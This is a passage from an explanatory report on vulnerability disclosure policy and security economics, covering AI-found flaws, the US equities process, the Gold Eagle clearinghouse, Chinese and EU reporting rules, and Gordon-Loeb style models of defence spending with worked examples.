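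Every victim of the Windows flaw lacked a patch that Microsoft had released two months earlier, so slow installation contributed to the damage. But if the NSA had reported the flaw five years sooner, most organisations would have had time to patch or replace their machines routinely. The NSA also had to warn Microsoft in a hurry, because it could not be sure what the thieves had.

The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group had been using versions of NSA-linked tools since March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after seeing them in an attack. Neither leaks nor reconstruction require anyone to rediscover a flaw independently, so the rediscovery rates measured by RAND and others understate the risk of keeping a flaw secret.

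### Vulnerabilities found by AI

The charter does not exempt a flaw just because a model found it. If an NSA analyst uses Mythos to find the missing check in the photo library, the flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known, so it qualifies for review. If an Anthropic partner finds it and reports it to the maintainer, the government has not discovered the flaw, and the board has no role. If a contractor runs its own model and sells the NSA access to phones, but not the technical details, the situation would resemble the FBI's iPhone case. The charter also exempts flaws found through open, unclassified research that the government funds.

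The larger difficulty is the number of flaws to review. In April 2026 alone, Mythos found 90 critical flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*. That is more than twice as many flaws as the US government disclosed in all of 2023. If an agency brought the board the 1,094 high or critical flaws that outside firms had confirmed for Anthropic by May, the board would need about 182 hours to spend ten minutes on each. Even if agencies disputed only one in ten, the board would need about 18 hours of meetings. The board could decide in batches, for example by disclosing every flaw in widely used open-source software unless an agency objects, but the charter has no such rule.

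Healey and Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process must change to handle the large number of vulnerabilities AI is expected to find. If the board can't keep up, the flaws it hasn't reviewed would stay secret while they wait, despite the charter's preference for disclosure.

Officials have confirmed less about the NSA and Mythos than much of the commentary suggests. In early April, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* (Uren, 2026) recommended that the NSA and Cyber Command have a version of Claude without its cyber safeguards. In June, President Trump ordered national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. In July, officials said a new government clearinghouse for software flaws would use Mythos (Morris, *White House Launches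 ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*). None of this shows that the NSA uses Mythos to find flaws for its own operations, though it would be surprising if the agency had no interest in doing so.

### When to use a cyber capability

An agency that keeps a flaw has to decide when to use it. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev modelled this choice in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014). In their model, the owner of a cyber capability may lose it either by using it or by waiting. They describe the capability with three quantities.

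The stakes, s, are what the owner of a capability would gain from using it now. They change from one period to the next, and the owner doesn't know them in advance. Stealth, S, is the chance that a capability used now will still work in the next period. Persistence, P, is the chance that an unused capability will still work in the next period. Rediscovery and patches that the maker releases for other reasons both lower persistence.

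The owner chooses a threshold T and uses the capability whenever the stakes reach it. If G(T) is the average gain on those occasions and w is the weight given to the next period compared with this one, the capability's value V is

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + w × S × V] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × w × P × V.

The first part covers periods in which the owner uses the capability, collects the gain and may still have it afterwards. The second covers periods of waiting. Using it now is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the owner should use it when s is at least w(P − S)V. Higher stealth (S) lowers this threshold because the capability is more likely to survive being used. Higher persistence (P) raises it because an unused capability is more likely to last until a bigger occasion.

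Suppose the agency can exploit the photo library once a month. The stakes are 1 in nine months out of ten, when it is doing routine spying, and 10 in the other month, when there is a crisis. Each use has a 50% chance of alerting the target and ending the capability. Rediscovery can also end it in any month. The agency values next month as much as this one (w = 1). The table compares RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year with the invented rate of 50% every 45 days used earlier.

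| | Slow rediscovery | Fast rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence per month | 99.5% | 63% |
| Stealth per month | 49.8% | 31.5% |
| Value if used only in a crisis | 18.3 | 2.5 |
| Value if used every month | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Lowest stakes that justify use | 9.1 | 0.9 |

The agency should save the flaw for a crisis if rediscovery is slow. If rediscovery is fast, the agency will probably lose the flaw before a crisis comes, so it does better to start spying at once. In this example, spying at once becomes the better choice when the monthly chance of rediscovery passes about 31%.

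The same figures also strengthen the case for reporting. The flaw's value to the agency falls from 18.3 in the slow case to 2.8 in the fast one, while phones and hospitals in the agency's own country are in more danger than before. If a patch were worth 5 to the public, the government should keep the flaw in the slow case and report it in the fast one. Axelrod and Iliev's equation leaves out this public benefit because it describes the owner's interest in a capability the owner already intends to use. An agency that follows only the equation will therefore use a flaw early when the country would be better off with a patch.

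AI can also favour early use by making it easier to replace a flaw once it is lost. If an agency's model can find another way into the phone within a week, the agency loses little when the target discovers the first. This works like higher stealth in the equation.

Axelrod and Iliev applied their model to Stuxnet, a worm that used four zero-days and damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The stakes were high and the attackers had no reason to expect the flaws to last, so prompt use was the better choice under the model. The model fits the case well, but Axelrod and Iliev chose the case after it was public, and nobody outside the governments involved can check what the attackers thought their chances were.

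### Concealing and revealing

A secret weapon helps a state win a war but can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examined this problem in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), with evidence from the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. In their account, a state weighs the political benefit of revealing a secret capability against the military advantage it would lose. That loss depends largely on how well the rival could counter the capability once it knew, and on whether the state has something else that does the same job. A state should therefore be most willing to reveal a capability that the rival can't easily counter and that the state could replace.

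A single vulnerability meets the first condition poorly. A navy can show that it is able to track submarines, and the rival may need years to build quieter ones. If an agency demonstrates the photograph to prove that it can break into the general's phone, the general can stop using the app that afternoon and the maintainer can patch the library within weeks. But if the agency only claims to have a way in, the rival has little reason to believe it.

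States partly avoid this problem by revealing that they have access without revealing the method. In June 2019 David Sanger and Nicole Perlroth of the *New York Times* reported that the United States had placed malware in Russia's power grid. National Security Council officials said they had no national security concerns about the details of the report. Russia could take the report as a warning without learning where to look, though a thorough search might still have found some of the malware.

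A state can reveal a model that finds vulnerabilities more easily than it can reveal a single vulnerability. A rival that hears of Mythos can't neutralise the capability by patching, because it would have to find and fix every flaw the model might find. The state can disclose one flaw to prove the capability and look for another. Green and Long's reasoning therefore suggests that AI should make states more willing to advertise their ability to find flaws while keeping the flaws themselves secret. This is an inference from a theory about older weapons, and a state may still conceal a model if it thinks an announcement would prompt its rival to build one.

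### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave the NSA a role in both patching flaws and examining new models.

Section 2(d) required the Treasury Secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The Treasury Secretary was to consult the National Cyber Director, the head of the NSA (acting for the Secretary of War) and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is to find and validate vulnerabilities, coordinate fixes and the distribution of patches, and keep participants from scanning the same software twice.

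Under Section 3, agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer gives the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and works with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before even a restricted release, such as Project Glasswing.

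If a developer makes its partners wait the full 30 days while rivals keep working, the partners lose 30 days of their head start. With a four-month head start, the phone maker in the earlier calculation had 29 days to spare, so it would now be one day late. The government could make up for this by using its 30 days to find and report flaws.

The order requires confidentiality, security and protection of the developer's intellectual property, but it has no rule for vulnerabilities that the government finds with the model. It doesn't mention the VEP, which would presumably apply as usual. A disputed case can take 13 business days to reach the board and then has to wait for the monthly meeting, while 30 calendar days contain only about 21 business days. Even if the NSA found a flaw on its first day with a model, the partners could have the model before the board decided whether to tell the software's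 maker. The order also doesn't specify whether the NSA may exploit flaws that companies report to the clearinghouse for patching. With a clear ban, the agency would lose some intelligence, but companies would have a reason to report flaws.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other gaps. Developers can decline to take part, the review may be too short to find the risks, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

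### Gold Eagle since July

The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities. Officials described the participants as open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies but would not name them (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, CNN).

In August CISA and the Treasury released Gold Eagle's software for receiving vulnerability reports. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it checks AI-assisted reports, removes duplicates and passes those that qualify for coordinated disclosure to VINCE, a platform where people who find vulnerabilities work on cases with vendors and coordinators. CERT/CC built VINCE and has run it since 2020. Gold Eagle therefore adds a sorting stage before an established process, and CISA tells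 people with ordinary reports to keep using VINCE directly.

On 28 October CISA's Jay Gazlay said that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, using AI to sort submissions. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, he adds that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored" and that he needs proof of a flaw's effect before telling anyone to act. His caseload figure is a forecast of volume, and it would be more useful to know how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped to patch and how much sooner than the makers would have done without it.

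A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked outside experts what the clearinghouse could achieve. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, thought it would be valuable if it checked findings before maintainers saw them, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she doubted it could stop people scanning the same software, since researchers around the world will scan whatever they like. She also said CERT/CC lacked the analysts for a programme of this size, and that the Treasury had no experience of coordinating disclosure and did not have researchers' trust.

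Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor saw no need for the clearinghouse and would rather restore CISA's staff and partnerships. Dan Lorenc, who heads the security firm Chainguard, wanted the government to concentrate on telling people which flaws matter and what to do about them. He considered the worry about false reports somewhat outdated, but curl's maintainers rejected more than half of one batch of reports, which suggests that false reports are still a problem for projects that receive unchecked findings. Lorenc has a stake in how the work is divided, because Chainguard runs its own coordination project, as do the Linux Foundation and IBM with Red Hat. The objections about CERT/CC's staffing and the Treasury's inexperience are the most persuasive, because they concern the steps where reports already pile up.

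Gold Eagle also gathers unpatched flaws in one place. Moussouris pointed out that a hacker who broke into it would not need to attack a thousand separate projects. The theft of EternalBlue shows that this is a realistic risk. Hashes like Anthropic's can't remove it, because a coordinator needs to read the report itself.

Companies also have legal worries. A lawyer warns in Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, that a bank reporting a flaw in its own systems may hand evidence to a regulator or to someone who later sues it. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, in late July the government had not explained how it would keep reports confidential or whether regulators could use them. A 2015 law protects companies from some liability when they share threat information, but the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026)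 that it was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. Because reporting is voluntary, companies that fear the consequences can choose not to report.

### Limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases

Section 3(c) of the executive order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or prior approval for new models. However, ten days after signing the order, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw a new model.

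The Congressional Research Service, the best official source, wrote on 9 July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, Anthropic had to take both Fable 5 and Mythos offline, and officials relaxed the order some weeks later. The first account mentions one model and the second mentions two, but they are compatible because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The measure, which CNN described as an export control ban, began on 12 June. CNN reported on 14 July that the government had lifted it, so it lasted at most 32 days.

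By contrast, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model, CNN reported. The request had no legal force, but after what had just happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had reason to think that refusing might bring an order.

The ban did not contradict the wording of Section 3(c), which says only that the new section creates no licensing power, and the government kept its existing powers over exports. But developers can't plan around a voluntary 30-day review if officials may also withdraw a model after its release for reasons they don't publish. CNN found that the apparently haphazard approach had led many in the AI industry to ask for more consistent rules. The ban also shortened the head start of defenders who were using Mythos 5 to repair their software, and it did not slow attackers with open-weight models.

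### Duties to report to the state in China and the European Union

The American process covers flaws that the government finds or buys, and Gold Eagle relies on volunteers. China's 2021 rule requires companies to report flaws they know about to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. It also encourages independent researchers to report to the state and forbids them to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because the company had reported a severe flaw in the logging library Log4j to the American foundation that maintains it without promptly telling the ministry.

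The ministry can use these reports to warn Chinese companies, but it also learns of flaws that nobody has patched yet. In the Atlantic Council report *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the information passes from the ministry to bodies connected with China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks from China. The timing is consistent with that, but it doesn't show which flaws came from mandatory reports. If Chinese companies now use AI to find flaws in bulk, the state will receive them all without having to search for them itself.

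The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to report, but only when they learn that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or after a severe security incident. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report on the vulnerability within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

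| | China | European Union | US Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | The maker learns of a vulnerability | The maker learns that attackers are using one | The reporter chooses to send it |
| First deadline | 2 days | 24 hours | None |
| Who receives it | A government ministry | A national response team and ENISA | The clearinghouse, which passes some cases to CERT/CC |

In the photo library example, a phone maker that sells in China has two days to report the missing check, even if nobody has exploited it. In the EU, the same maker doesn't have to report it until it learns that someone is sending malicious photographs, and then it has 24 hours. The EU duty doesn't apply to a volunteer who maintains the library without any commercial activity.

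In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that governments could use the reports for spying and that hackers would try to steal them. The final text lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries in exceptional cases, so that fewer people know about an unpatched flaw. The delay does not stop that team's own government from trying to use the flaw. Still, the European rule gives a state far less to stockpile than the Chinese one, because it covers only vulnerabilities that at least one attacker already has.

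## Calculating how much to spend on defence

A hospital that uses the invented photo library controls its own security budget, but not who finds the missing check or what a government does with it. The budget pays for system tests, barriers between machines and staff to install patches. The hospital has to set the budget before any attack shows whether the money was enough. Economists have a standard method for doing this. It works best when an organisation protects only itself and the attacker doesn't react.

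### Spending until the last dollar saves a dollar

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) considers one organisation and one set of information, such as the hospital's patient records. Let v be the chance that an attack on the records succeeds if the hospital spends nothing more on security, and let L be the potential loss. The expected loss is v × L. L already includes the chance of an attack, so a breach that would cost $16 million counts as $8 million if an attack has a 50% chance. In this example, suppose that an attack is certain and that a successful one would cost $8 million, so L is $8 million.

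If the hospital spends z dollars, the attack's chance of success falls from v to S(z, v). The hospital's net benefit is the reduction in its expected loss minus what it spent:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns, so each extra dollar spent on defence lowers an attack's chance of success by less than the dollar before it. The hospital should therefore keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar, because any spending beyond that point saves less than it costs.

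One of their formulas for the remaining chance is S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. At a budget of z, the next dollar then saves avL/(az + 1)² dollars. Setting this equal to one gives

z = (√(avL) − 1)/a.

Suppose v is 0.5 and a is 0.000004 per dollar. Then avL is 16, its square root is 4, and z is 3/0.000004, or $750,000. The remaining chance is 0.5/4, or 12.5%.

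| Spending | Chance that the attack succeeds | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $4 million | $4 million |
| $250,000 | 25% | $2 million | $2.25 million |
| $750,000 | 12.5% | $1 million | $1.75 million |
| $1.75 million | 6.25% | $500,000 | $2.25 million |

Each halving of the risk costs twice as much as the one before. The hospital stops at 12.5% because the next halving would cost another $1 million and save only $500,000. Even the best budget leaves that 12.5% chance of a successful attack, so whether the hospital is breached in a given year doesn't prove whether it spent enough.

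If v were 0.125 instead, avL would be 4 and the best budget would be $250,000. If v were below about 3%, the hospital should spend nothing more. The best budget therefore depends heavily on v, a probability nobody observes, since the hospital sees only whether a breach happened. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that no simple procedure exists for finding v.

In this example, underestimating v costs the hospital more than overestimating it. If the hospital believes that v is 12.5% when it is really 50%, it spends $250,000 on defence, and its total cost is $500,000 higher than necessary. If it believes that v is 50% when it is really 12.5%, it spends $750,000, and its total cost is only $250,000 higher than necessary. With this formula and these numbers, a hospital that can't decide between the two estimates does better to act on the higher one.

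A higher v doesn't always justify more spending. In Gordon and Loeb's other formula, S = v^(az + 1), information that is already very exposed is also very expensive to protect. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending pays only if v is between about 10% and 70%. They also mention a company's plan to sell one of its business units. If so many people know of the plan that any of them could leak it, watching them all may cost more than it saves. The same may be true of old medical equipment that its manufacturer no longer patches, which the hospital might do better to replace or disconnect than to keep protecting.

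### The 37% limit and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both formulas, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and it is often much lower. The hospital's budget of $750,000 is 19% of its expected loss of $4 million. When v is 0.125, the budget of $250,000 is 25% of the expected loss of $1 million, which is the highest share possible under the formula v/(az + 1).

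*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) found a more general condition: the limit holds if each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by a percentage that stays the same or shrinks. Mathematicians call such a curve log-convex. For example, if the first $100,000 cuts the risk by 30%, the next $100,000 can cut the remaining risk by at most 30%.

Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best budget z. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar cut the loss remaining at that point by at least the same fraction, so the original expected loss was at least R × e^(z/R). The ratio of z to the original loss is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R). That expression is largest when z equals R, so the best budget is at most 1/e of the original expected loss.

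Lelarge also gives a reason to expect such a curve. Suppose an organisation can choose among many protections that work independently, so that an attacker has to get past each one. If it is sensible, it first buys those that cut the risk most for the money, so later purchases cut the risk less for the same money.

But enough spending can remove some threats completely, and then the limit can fail. Suppose that $4 million would remove the threat to the hospital's records, and that the risk falls with the square of the share of that sum still unspent. Spending $2 million leaves half unspent, which cuts the risk to a quarter of what it was. This is the best budget, and it is 50% of the expected loss. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used curves of this kind to show that the best budget can come arbitrarily close to 50% under Gordon and Loeb's original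 assumptions. It can approach 100% if one relaxes a technical condition on the curve's smoothness.

The limit also assumes that the organisation already has basic security in place. Suppose the hospital has to spend $500,000 on staff and equipment before any other spending has an effect. With v at 50%, its best total spend rises to $1.25 million, or 31% of the expected loss. With v at 12.5%, it would pay $750,000 to save $500,000, so it should spend nothing. A small clinic with no security staff may therefore be right, on its own figures, to spend nothing, while a large hospital with the same risk improves the security it already has.

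*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, says that the 37% rule does not always hold. It suggests that managers ask repeatedly what another $1 million would save. In its example, a company has a database worth $100 million and a 20% chance of a breach. The first million halves that chance and saves $10 million. The next two save about $3.3 million and $1.7 million, and the fourth saves exactly $1 million, so the company stops there. This method needs no formula, but managers still have to estimate how much each million reduces the risk.

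Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume an organisation that considers a certain loss of $1 million as bad as a one in eight chance of losing $8 million. A hospital that would have to close after losing $8 million should consider the second worse, so it has reason to spend more than the model recommends. The 37% limit is therefore useful for checking a company's budget for routine losses, but it is a poor basis for capping spending on a power grid. The model also covers only a single period with fixed risks. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that arrive in bursts.

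### Sharing a defence

So far the hospital has counted only its own losses. A breach also harms its patients and other organisations, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* adds their losses to L to calculate the best budget for society. If the hospital would lose $8 million and everyone else $24 million, L is $32 million and that budget is $1.75 million, but a hospital that considers only its own losses spends $750,000.

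The gap grows when many organisations depend on the same defence. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city wall to explain three ways their efforts can combine. If the wall's strength is the sum of all the builders' work, the city's safety depends on total effort. If attackers will climb over the lowest section, it depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best single effort, or "best shot".

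The photo library is close to the total-effort case, because an hour spent checking its code protects every user, whoever pays for it. Suppose that 100 companies use it, that each would lose $8 million in an attack, and that their combined spending reduces the risk by the same formula as before. Considering only its own losses, each company wants total spending to be $750,000. Once one company has paid that, another dollar would reduce any other company's expected loss by less than a dollar, so the others add nothing and the risk stays at 12.5%. Together, the 100 companies stand to lose $800 million, so the best total for the group is $9.75 million, or $97,500 each, which would cut the risk to 1.25%.

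All 100 companies would be better off if everyone paid, but if 99 of them pay, the last can save its $97,500 while its expected loss rises by only about $1,000. In Varian's model, adding identical companies doesn't change the total they voluntarily spend, but it increases the total they ought to spend. The company that gains most from each dollar pays for everything, even if another could do the work more cheaply. A company that can commit early to paying nothing may also shift the cost to the others.

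Embargoes and restricted access to a dangerous model are weakest-link defences, because one participant who talks can end an embargo for everyone and one careless member can let an outsider use the model. Nobody gains from being more careful than the least careful member, so the outcome depends on whoever finds care hardest or values it least. If all members are identical, they can reach the best outcome without any payments, provided each expects the others to make the effort. But real members differ, and Varian finds that such systems become less reliable as they grow, because each new member may be the weakest.

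Finding one particular flaw is closer to the best-shot case. Once one competent team finds and reports the missing check, the other 99 companies learn nothing by finding it again. The cheapest plan is for one team to search each library, which is why Gold Eagle tries to prevent duplicate scans. But if everyone assumes someone else is searching, nobody will search. Installing the patch is different again, because each company has to do it itself.

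Lelarge studied networks in which one infected computer can infect others, and found that organisations acting in their own interest always invest too little in protection. In some cases, a company is safer when others protect themselves, so it has less reason to protect itself. In other cases, protection works well only if many companies have it, so each has more reason to invest once the others do, but they can all end up waiting for each other. Subsidising the first companies to invest could help end the waiting, but companies that are safe because of their neighbours will need a continuing incentive to invest.

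### Why open-source software lacks money

A volunteer who maintains the photo library bears almost none of the losses from a flaw in it. The companies that would bear them get the library free, and some don't know that their products contain it. Even if each company correctly follows the Gordon-Loeb rule for itself, the total spent on securing the library will still be far too small.

AI has made the shortage more visible by increasing the number of reported flaws. Anthropic's $4 million donation to open-source security organisations comes to about $900 for each of the 4,458 reported flaws that still had no known patch in November. That might pay for about a day of an engineer's work on each, with nothing left for installing updates or checking new code. The company's usage credits can pay for scans and draft patches, but not for the living costs of volunteers who review the results.

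*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that open-source projects, small companies and local utilities will improve their defences slowly without outside help because they often lack money, expertise and a sense of urgency. It recommends that Congress fund work on those defences and that technology companies release some of their security tools as open source. It also proposes that a new or existing non-profit pool expertise and pay for continuing work while leaving projects independent. CSIS does not say how much Congress should provide.

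Continuing payments would suit the problem better than one-off donations, because maintainers have to check new code every year. If the fund were voluntary, each of the 100 companies would still be tempted to save its $97,500. Public money avoids this because taxpayers can't opt out, but the library's many users in other countries would still pay nothing. CSIS also proposes that the US government set minimum security requirements for the software that it and its contractors buy. If the requirements covered the open-source code in those products, suppliers would have to spend some of their own money on it.

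Legal liability is another way to make someone pay. In the total-effort case, Varian shows that a fine can produce the right amount of effort if it equals everyone else's losses and falls on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. For the photo library, that is probably the maintainer, who could not pay and would be more likely to abandon the project. It makes more sense to put the duty on companies that sell products containing the library, as the European Union does by exempting non-commercial volunteers from its reporting rules. In the weakest-link case, Varian finds that a court has to set a standard of care and charge only those who fall below it, because making people pay for every failure is not enough. With a standard in place, everyone also knows how much effort to expect from the others.

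### Attackers who react

Gordon and Loeb assume the chance of an attack is the same whatever the hospital does. But a criminal who wants money will compare the likely takings with the cost of trying. If a successful attack on the hospital would bring him $1 million, and an attempt costs $100,000 in skilled labour, he will attack only if his chance of success is above 10%.

At the hospital's earlier budget of $750,000, the attack has a 12.5% chance of success, so the attacker goes ahead. If the hospital spends $1 million, the chance falls to 10% and the attack is no longer profitable. The hospital then expects no loss, so its total cost falls from $1.75 million to $1 million. The last $250,000 of spending is therefore worth far more than the Gordon-Loeb calculation suggests.

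Now suppose AI does most of the labour and an attempt costs $10,000. To make the attack unprofitable, the hospital would have to reduce the chance of success to 1%, which would cost $12.25 million, more than a breach would. It should go back to spending $750,000 and expect to be a target. The hospital's best budget rises to $1.75 million as the cost of an attempt falls to $62,500, then drops to $750,000 once attempts cost less than that. A lower security budget may therefore mean that attacks have become too cheap to deter.

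*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds similar jumps in a model where both sides choose how much to spend. As a system's initial vulnerability changes, the defender's best choice can switch abruptly from spending heavily to spending nothing. The defender may have good reason to spend as much as the full loss L, and the Gordon-Loeb budget is too low for a broad range of systems. These results assume an attacker who calculates correctly and cares only about money, but a state that wants a particular general's messages may keep attacking at a loss.

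Varian reaches a similar conclusion by comparing each side's cost per unit of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower, the defender spends just enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to do everything possible to resist. A fall in the attacker's costs can therefore move a defender from inexpensive deterrence to a permanent and expensive contest, even if its systems have no new weaknesses.

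Attackers can also go elsewhere. Suppose two identical hospitals have each spent $750,000 on defence, and a criminal will attack whichever is easier. Each has a one in two chance of being the target. If one spends another $10,000, the criminal attacks the other. The first hospital's expected loss falls by $500,000, but the second's rises by the same amount, so patients as a whole are barely safer. The second hospital then has a reason to spend a little more than the first.

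Here the hospitals may spend too much, whereas the 100 companies that shared the photo library spent too little. The difference depends on whether a protection stops attacks or redirects them. Fixing the shared library protects both hospitals and removes one of the criminal's methods. A fund that has to choose between the hospitals' own defences and the library would usually do more good by paying for the library.

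### Small targets become worth attacking

Some poorly protected organisations have had few attacks because nobody thought them worth attacking. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the work of studying a program, writing an exploit and testing it, which is much the same whether the program has fifty users or fifty million. Attackers therefore concentrated on widely used software.

Suppose that 50 clinics use a specialised booking program, and that an attack on each has a 10% chance of succeeding and brings in $2,000 if it does. An attacker can expect to make $10,000 from attacking them all. If the exploit costs $30,000 in labour to build, no criminal who is after money will build it. If an AI agent can build it for $500, the attack becomes profitable, even though the program is no weaker than before. A clinic that estimated its risk from past attacks would have put the chance of an attack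 at almost zero, and that estimate would now be too low.

Zhuo and colleagues also expect attackers to make more money from each victim. Criminals have usually encrypted a victim's files and demanded a ransom because it took too long to work out what each victim would pay most to protect. An AI agent could read the documents and images on a computer and adapt its demands to them. Attackers can also use a poorly protected system to get into a more valuable one. Early tests of AI agents support these arguments about costs, but Zhuo and colleagues don't measure how many small organisations criminals now attack.

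Small organisations can't respond as a bank would. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, observes that they can't afford large security teams or the most skilled staff. CSIS says moving to cloud services helps somewhat, because a small company there gets much the same protection as a large one. Much of the company's security becomes a fixed cost that the provider spreads over many customers, just as an attacker spreads the cost of an exploit over many victims. The clinic still has to protect its own connection to the cloud, and a water company still has to protect its pumps, which can't be moved there.

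### What happens when both sides search harder

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to carry out a successful attack compared with how hard it is to prevent one. People sometimes measure it by comparing what the two sides spend, but Lohn points out that estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2021), whom Lohn cites, argue that when both sides invest more, the effect on the balance can depend on how much they already invest. AI makes it urgent to understand this effect because it lets attackers and defenders increase their searches at the same time.

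A small calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose a program contains 20 vulnerabilities. An attacker and a defender each find any given one with probability p, independently of each other, and the defender instantly patches whatever it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. For a single flaw, the chance of this is p × (1 − p). For all 20, it is

1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]^20.

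| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only the attacker finds, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% |

When both sides search badly, the attacker often finds nothing. As both improve, the danger first rises, because the attacker finds more flaws while the defender still misses many. It falls only once both find most of the flaws, because the defender then leaves so few behind. The defender is no safer when both sides find 90% of the flaws than when both find 10%, and no safer at 99% than at 1%. Better tools for everyone can therefore make software less secure for years before they make it more secure, and a rise in attacks during those years would not show that defenders are bound to lose.

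The most important assumption is instant patching. If both sides find 99% of the flaws but only 90% of the defender's patches reach users in time, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw rises from 18% to 90%. Even if both sides found every flaw, the chance would still be about 88%. With the patching delays of 2026, better searching alone won't bring defenders to the safe end of the table.

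The example also assumes a fixed number of flaws. With 200 flaws instead of 20, the attacker's chance at 99% is 86%. Maintainers can reduce the number by fixing flaws, but new code adds more. CSIS reports that some experts warn that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10% of the code it writes.

Other assumptions make the example too pessimistic. It assumes a single flaw is enough to let the attacker in, although many systems have several layers of defence. If an attacker has to break through two layers, each with its own 20 flaws, the attacker's chance of success at 99% falls from 18% to about 3%. The example also assumes that the attacker and defender search independently. If both use the same model and it leads them to the same flaws, the defender patches what the attacker finds. Frequent rediscovery would then help a defender who patches quickly.

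The attacker and defender also need not be equally good at finding flaws. If the attacker finds half of the flaws and the defender finds 99%, the attacker has about a 10% chance of getting in. If the defender finds only 10%, the attacker is almost certain to get in. A defender with early access to a better model may therefore avoid many of the dangerous cases in the middle of the table, while one without access may face the worst of them.

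For a given attacker, more searching always helps the defender, but the first efforts may help very little. Suppose the attacker finds half of the 20 flaws and a successful attack would cost a software maker $1 million. Suppose also that every $100,000 the maker spends on searching halves the share of flaws it misses.

| Spending on searching | Share of flaws missed | Chance that the attacker gets in | Saved by the last $100,000 |
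|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | almost 100% | |
| $100,000 | 50% | 99.7% | $3,000 |
| $200,000 | 25% | 93% | $66,000 |
| $300,000 | 12.5% | 72% | $206,000 |
| $400,000 | 6.3% | 47% | $255,000 |
| $500,000 | 3.1% | 27% | $200,000 |
| $600,000 | 1.6% | 15% | $125,000 |
| $700,000 | 0.8% | 8% | $70,000 |

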